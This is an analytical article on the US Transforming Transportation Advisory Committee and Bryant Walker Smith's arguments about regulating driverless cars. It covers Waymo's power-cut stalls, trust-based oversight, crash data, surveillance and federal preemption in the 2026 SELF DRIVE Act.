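The first responder section lists nine kinds of trouble that emergency crews had reported with driverless cars, but notes that most encounters passed without incident. The ninth is that cars struggled at intersections where the signals weren't working, and stopped in hazardous places when a power cut or heavy mobile phone use slowed their contact with human advisers. Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's transportation director, had raised a similar problem at the first meeting, saying that California had not anticipated vehicles being cut off when mobile networks failed.

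In December 2025, a year after the committee adopted the report, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo cars that had stopped in the road added to the gridlock. Waymo said its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that they should go. With so many signals out at once, the requests piled up and some cars waited too long for an answer.

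This is very close to what TTAC had described, although Waymo blamed a backlog of requests and the committee had written about slow communications. The two problems need different remedies, since better phone coverage would not clear a backlog. The committee was describing incidents that had already happened, and Quinalty, Waymo's head of federal policy, belonged to the subcommittee that described them. The proposed workplan would have covered how cars behave when public infrastructure or communications fail, but it's hard to say whether a plan begun in 2025 would have changed anything by that December.

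### After the change of administration

The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) renewed TTAC's charter in the summer of 2024 for two years, until July 2026 (*Notice To Renew the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee (TTAC)*, 2024). The members expected to continue and offered to help USDOT "for as long as TTAC can assist", but there is no sign that they met after December 2024.

In May 2025 the new administration created its own panel, the USDOT Advisory Board. According to the US Department of Transportation, the board's tasks include identifying investment opportunities in transportation technology and innovation, which overlaps with TTAC's subject. Greg Regan, who leads the AFL-CIO's transport unions, observed in The American Prospect (2025) that the board had no labour representatives. TTAC had two labour representatives, including one from Regan's organisation.

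That August, USDOT dismissed the members of its advisory committees all at once. *Aviation and rail safety advisers dismissed over DEI and climate concerns* (Pawlyk and Acharya, 2025) reported that some committees had been dissolved and others had lost all their members. The department told NOTUS that it was not permanently disbanding any committees and would accept applications for new members for 30 days. It complained that some committees had not met in over a year, that others had produced no advice, and that people interested only in diversity and climate had overrun some of them. TTAC had met eight months earlier and produced a long report, though the report often mentioned equity and climate.

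TTAC's members probably lost their seats then, if they still had them, but neither account names the committee. Congressman John Garamendi's office listed nine affected committees when House Democrats demanded their return. TTAC was not among them, but the list was incomplete. The Eno Center for Transportation counted seven USDOT committees terminated in 2025 and 30 still officially active, with only 19 meetings among them. TTAC could have been in either group. USDOT does not appear to have published a later renewal, and without one the committee's authority ended in July 2026.

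It is also unclear whether USDOT acted on any of the recommendations. Polly Trottenberg, the deputy secretary who received them in December 2024, warned the members that tighter budgets might limit what the department could do. Even if USDOT takes a step the report recommended, it may be hard to show that the committee was the reason, because much of the advice is to consider, explore or continue something. For instance, NHTSA could follow the advice to keep the Standing General Order simply by not cancelling it.

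## What Smith argued in his own name

TTAC's rules allowed each member to attach a signed comment of up to 200 words to any chapter of the report, and Smith wrote one for each of the five chapters. He could say more in February 2026, when he testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on self-driving cars. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, the other witnesses were Lars Moravy of Tesla, Mauricio Peña of Waymo and Jeff Farrah of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, so Smith was the only one from outside the industry. Three Democratic senators sent him written questions afterwards, and he returned 21 pages of answers.

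### Judging the company

Smith regards the company behind an automated vehicle as its driver, so he proposes judging the company, whose trustworthiness he considers the best available proxy for the safety of its vehicles. Investigators can work out how a vehicle performed in a crash if the data are available and credible, but predicting how safely it will drive is much harder. Serious crashes are rare, so a direct test takes what Smith called "literally millions of miles" of real driving, and a regulator may have to decide before anyone has driven them.

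In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) equated trustworthiness with integrity and described it as a promise that a company makes and keeps. The company explains what it is doing, why it believes this is reasonably safe, and why anyone else should believe it. It promises to market only what it believes to be safe, to be candid about its limits and failures, and to make things right when it fails. To keep that promise, it must manage public expectations, supervise the product for its whole life, and deal with harm promptly, fully and in public. Smith told the committee that "safety is a marriage, not a wedding," so a company needs to update its safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, for as long as the vehicles are on the road.

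He gave the senators two examples of companies that had been, at best, sloppy with safety data. In 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, and a robotaxi run by Cruise then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video of the first collision, but did not show or mention the dragging. It settled with her on undisclosed terms and paid a criminal fine.

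The other example concerns a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver assistance went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data from the crash. After an independent expert recovered the data from the car, Tesla acknowledged that it also had them on its servers. A jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages, and a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. The case is evidence about Tesla's candour but not about the safety of an ADS, because a human was supposed to be supervising the car.

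Both failures became known only after someone had been hurt, too late for a regulator deciding whether to let a company's vehicles onto the road. Trustworthiness has to be measurable earlier to be a useful proxy. In his comment on TTAC's AI chapter, Smith suggested learning from BASICs, the categories that the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), USDOT's truck and bus safety agency, uses to score trucking firms. FMCSA sorts violations and crashes under headings such as unsafe driving, drivers' hours and vehicle maintenance, and compares each firm with similar ones to decide where to intervene. Smith did not say which lessons from BASICs would apply to automated driving.

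A version for robotaxis might record how often a company had to correct its first account of a crash, how long it took to hand over data, and whether it revised its safety case after a failure. Cruise would have done badly on the first measure and Tesla on the second. But there are only a few robotaxi companies to compare, whereas FMCSA can compare a trucking firm with many others. A candid company might also look worse than a secretive one because it reports more of its problems, and an honest company can still build a bad system.

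Smith considers it a betrayal of trust to force injured people into private arbitration or to buy their silence in a settlement. A regulator could easily check for an arbitration clause by reading the terms of service. Smith noted that the victims of the 2019 crash could sue Tesla only because they were not its customers. When senators raised arbitration at the hearing, Moravy and Peña said their companies would take legal responsibility for hardware or software failures. That commitment does not fully address Smith's objections, because he also objects that arbitration clauses often rule out class actions and can prevent the public from learning about a pattern of failures. He added that a blind passenger who dislikes a robotaxi company's terms cannot decide to drive instead.

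### Waymo's record

If a company has already driven enough miles, regulators could judge it by its crash record rather than its character. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, told the committee that Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. He said they had been in a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or worse as human drivers over the same distance in the same cities and conditions. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, cited an industry report on San Francisco, where Waymo's cars had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 8.04.

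This is a strong objection for Waymo, which has the millions of miles that Smith thought regulators would have to do without. It is weaker for a new company, or for an established one about to start driving in snow. Even Waymo's record is too short for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes. At the US rate that Smith gives for 2021, 13 deaths per billion miles, human drivers would cause only two or three deaths in 200 million miles.

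The figures also depend on data that come largely from the company, so a regulator still has to decide whether to believe them, and outside checks help with that. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on its first 25 million driverless miles, and Peña reported that property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than for human drivers and injury claims 92 per cent lower. Claims are good evidence because the other party usually has a reason to make one, regardless of what the company wants. The testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme and found that it follows industry standards.

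Smith credited Waymo with explaining publicly why its cars had blocked streets during the San Francisco power cut, but thought the company had drawn too narrow a lesson. Waymo described the power cut as "an event of this magnitude", although it affected part of one city where only a couple of thousand robotaxis were operating. A large earthquake or a mass evacuation would be far worse.

Smith had also assumed that, after the Cruise crash, every company would make its cars able to detect someone underneath them. Waymo's cars later killed a cat and then a dog in circumstances that suggested to him that he was wrong. His standard here is whether a company learns from failures, including other companies' failures. That standard is demanding and sensible, but much harder to score than whether a crash report was late.

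Shepardson (2026), in *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China*, reported that federal agencies were investigating a Waymo vehicle's collision with a child near an elementary school and Waymo robotaxis that drove past school buses as children got on or off. Peña told the hearing that, by Waymo's analysis, a human driver would have done the child more harm.

### The same standards for human drivers

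In his comment on TTAC's automated driving chapter, Smith asked how expectations for automated driving should compare with those for conventional driving. He started from what he called "three irreconcilable premises":

1. The law should ask the same of automated and conventional driving, whether the subject is safety, public health, fairness, the environment, insurance or the reporting of crashes.
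2. Today's standards are too low.
3. Governments can raise them more easily for automated vehicles than for human drivers.

All three can be true at once, because a government could raise the standards for everyone. They conflict only when the government is unwilling to raise them for human drivers, which Smith thinks is usually the case. It then has to choose between equal standards and higher ones.

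NHTSA's Standing General Order, for example, requires crash reports for automated vehicles that nobody files for an ordinary collision between two human drivers. Dropping the order would make the rules equal, but the government would lose much of what it knows about automated vehicles. Smith would instead have USDOT collect information on every vehicle crash. Until that happens, automated vehicles will look unusually troublesome simply because more of their crashes are on record.

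Smith thinks everyone should carry the millions of dollars of insurance that European countries require, while many American states require only tens of thousands. Suppose a car injures a pedestrian whose care will cost $2 million. If the driver was a human with minimum insurance, the pedestrian may recover very little of that. If the law required European levels of cover for robotaxis alone, someone hit by a robotaxi could recover the full amount, but the robotaxi company would have a cost that its human competitors don't. It would probably raise fares, and some of its passengers would go back to driving themselves. If robotaxis are much safer than human drivers, the rule would then lead to more injuries.

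Smith is "reluctantly inclined" to seek some of these improvements through automated driving alone, but concedes that doing so puts a unique burden on it and could slow its "potentially immense benefits". He doesn't say how large a delay he would accept. This is the main gap in the argument, because whether a rule is worth having depends on how much it slows deployment and how much safer the vehicles are.

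Smith sometimes favours equal treatment. California funds transport for disabled people partly through a five-cent fee on each Uber and Lyft trip. Smith praised the programme but told Senator Tammy Duckworth that all taxpayers, or at least all road users, should pay for accessible transport. He proposed adding a penny a gallon to the federal fuel tax, an increase that would fall mostly on conventional drivers.

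His wider answer to the charge that caution costs lives is that Americans are dying for other reasons. In another comment in the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee report, he set out road deaths per billion vehicle-miles:

| Place | 2000 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 13 |
| Canada | 15 | 7 |
| Australia | 16 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 5 |
| Massachusetts | 8 | 7 |
| South Carolina | 24 | 21 |

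In 2000 the American road death rate was level with Canada's and slightly lower than Australia's. By 2021 both countries had cut their rates by more than half, while the American rate had fallen by about an eighth. Using 2021 makes the United States look a little worse, since it was the first of three consecutive years with more than 40,000 American road deaths, but that hardly accounts for a gap this wide. The other countries made their reductions without robotaxis. As Smith (2026) told the committee in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, "These countries aren't hiding some vast secret fleet of AVs."

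The comparison shows that a country can save many lives with ordinary measures, but the United States may not adopt them. If Americans won't accept the policies that worked in Australia, automated driving could matter more in the United States than in countries with safer roads. Smith would tell a community considering a ban that people should be "concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving".

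### Cameras and surveillance

The ordinary measures Smith wants include automated enforcement. In the comment with the death figures, he urged USDOT to prioritize its responsible use for speed limits and other safety-critical rules. He also recommended narrower lanes, tighter corners, and alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the car.

He is uneasy, though, about who would control this technology. In his written answers, he said automated driving could protect people by following traffic rules consistently, but could also give "vast power over our everyday lives" to a few companies, or to governments whose favour they want. Robotaxis carry cameras through a city all day, and a government that would need a warrant to collect information itself can sometimes get it from a company. At the hearing, Peña said Waymo requires a valid legal order before it shares information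 that identifies riders. Smith thinks the law should require this protection, because a company can change its own policy.

His AI comment quoted an 1838 South Carolina court opinion about railways. The judge thought railways were immensely valuable, and argued that their owners must answer for their wrongs or "become the tyrants of the day".

In his December 2024 exchange with Gallego over the word "surveillance," Smith wanted to separate trivial privacy risks from serious ones to avoid causing undue fear, according to the Transforming Transportation Advisory Committee minutes. Gallego replied that the word itself would signal to the public that they should be concerned. Carol Flannagan, a transportation researcher at the University of Michigan, explained that the committee meant to leave the choice of word to USDOT.

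Smith's distinction is reasonable because a camera that photographs only speeding cars collects much less data than one that logs every number plate and keeps the list. But the difference may lie only in software and storage rules, which an agency can change without altering the camera, so a risk that is trivial now might grow.

Flannagan argued in her signed comment that even if speed cameras barely affect privacy, they may have other serious effects on some groups. She gave the example of plate readers near poor neighbourhoods, which lead to fines with little benefit to safety. In her view, how an agency uses a camera matters at least as much as whether anyone calls it monitoring. Smith's phrase "responsible use" could cover this concern, but he did not say what such use would require.

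### Preemption and the February hearing

Smith and the industry witnesses disagreed most sharply over federal preemption of state and local authority, which Smith called "profoundly short-sighted". Both sides wanted the federal government to do more, and Smith asked Congress to give USDOT instructions and the money to carry them out.

Part of his reasoning is about safety. States can order unsafe vehicles and drivers off the road, and state juries can hold a manufacturer liable when federal standards have fallen behind. He also doubts that NHTSA could take over this work. Senator Maria Cantwell said at the hearing that the agency had lost a quarter of its staff in a year, and Smith wrote that its automated driving team was smaller than the workforce of a single McDonald's restaurant. Smith has himself been an expert witness for the state of California.

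He also thinks people accept change more easily when they have some control over it, and he compared local rules to a steam valve on a boiler. He would advise a town against banning automated vehicles, but wants it to have the choice. He said the industry could survive a few modern versions of Mackinac Island, a Michigan resort that bans cars.

His most persuasive argument is that preemption may not give companies the certainty they want. The federal vehicle safety law of 1966 prevents states from setting their own standards on matters a federal standard already covers, but it also provides that meeting a federal standard does not protect a manufacturer from being sued. Despite this seemingly clear language, the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 against a crash victim who had sued because a car had no airbag. The federal standard had let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts.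 In 2011, 45 years after the law was passed, the Court allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt, although that standard also gave manufacturers a choice.

Smith expects the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) to cause more trouble of this kind, and gave the senators a dozen questions about its preemption language. Under one part of the bill, a state may not prohibit a manufacturer from offering an automated vehicle for sale, but another part preserves state laws relating to sales. He asked whether a city could require basic manual controls so that a firefighter could move a stalled robotaxi, and whether a state could require a company to update its safety case after ten years. He also asked whether a state would have any authority over a manufacturer that runs its own robotaxi service.

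Congress could settle several of these questions by redrafting the bill, so they are a stronger objection to this text than to preemption in general. The Supreme Court cases are better evidence for Smith's broader claim, because the 1966 law seemed clear when Congress wrote it.

The industry's case starts from the fact that the same software drives the car on both sides of a state line. According to The Washington Times (2026), Moravy told the committee that differing state rules create uncertainty and asked for a consistent path across all 50 states. Peña said fragmented rules slow investment and give people unequal access to the technology. His proposed framework would require a safety case, create a national database of crashes and mileage, and remove the requirement for steering wheels and pedals in vehicles designed to drive themselves. Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, went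 further and called inaction by Congress "unsafe". If automated vehicles prevent as many injuries as Waymo's figures suggest, delaying them in any state does mean more people get hurt.

Waymo has nevertheless grown quickly under the present arrangement. By Peña's account, it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas across five states. Smith sees an advantage in the differences between states, because some companies prefer the certainty they find in California and others the flexibility they find in Texas. Still, Waymo might have grown faster under one set of rules, and a smaller company may find it harder to deal with each state separately.

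Farrah and Peña also warned that China would take the lead if Congress failed to act. Smith replied that Congress cannot override Chinese law, and that companies in China have to negotiate with each city before running cars there without a safety driver. This is a good answer to the idea that needing local permission holds a country back, but it doesn't address the heavy state support that Farrah described.

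Two insurers' associations did not share the industry's view and wanted states to keep a central role, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety, State Involvement Should Be Central to AV Regulation, Says Trades* (2026). Farrah himself said that states and cities would still have a role under a federal framework. He and Smith may therefore be closer in principle than they sounded, but Smith was worried about the wording of the statute, which courts would have to interpret.

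The SELF DRIVE Act was introduced in the House on 5 February, the day after the hearing. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would set safety standards, preempt state laws on automated vehicles and allow vehicles without manual controls, and that unions had resisted it. On 10 February, a subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* (2026) still listed it at the committee stage in mid-August. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

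A narrower proposal, a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles, has advanced more easily. On 22 May, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), the $580 billion transportation bill that includes it. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, called it significant bipartisan progress but was unsure whether either chamber would agree on broader rules for automated vehicles.
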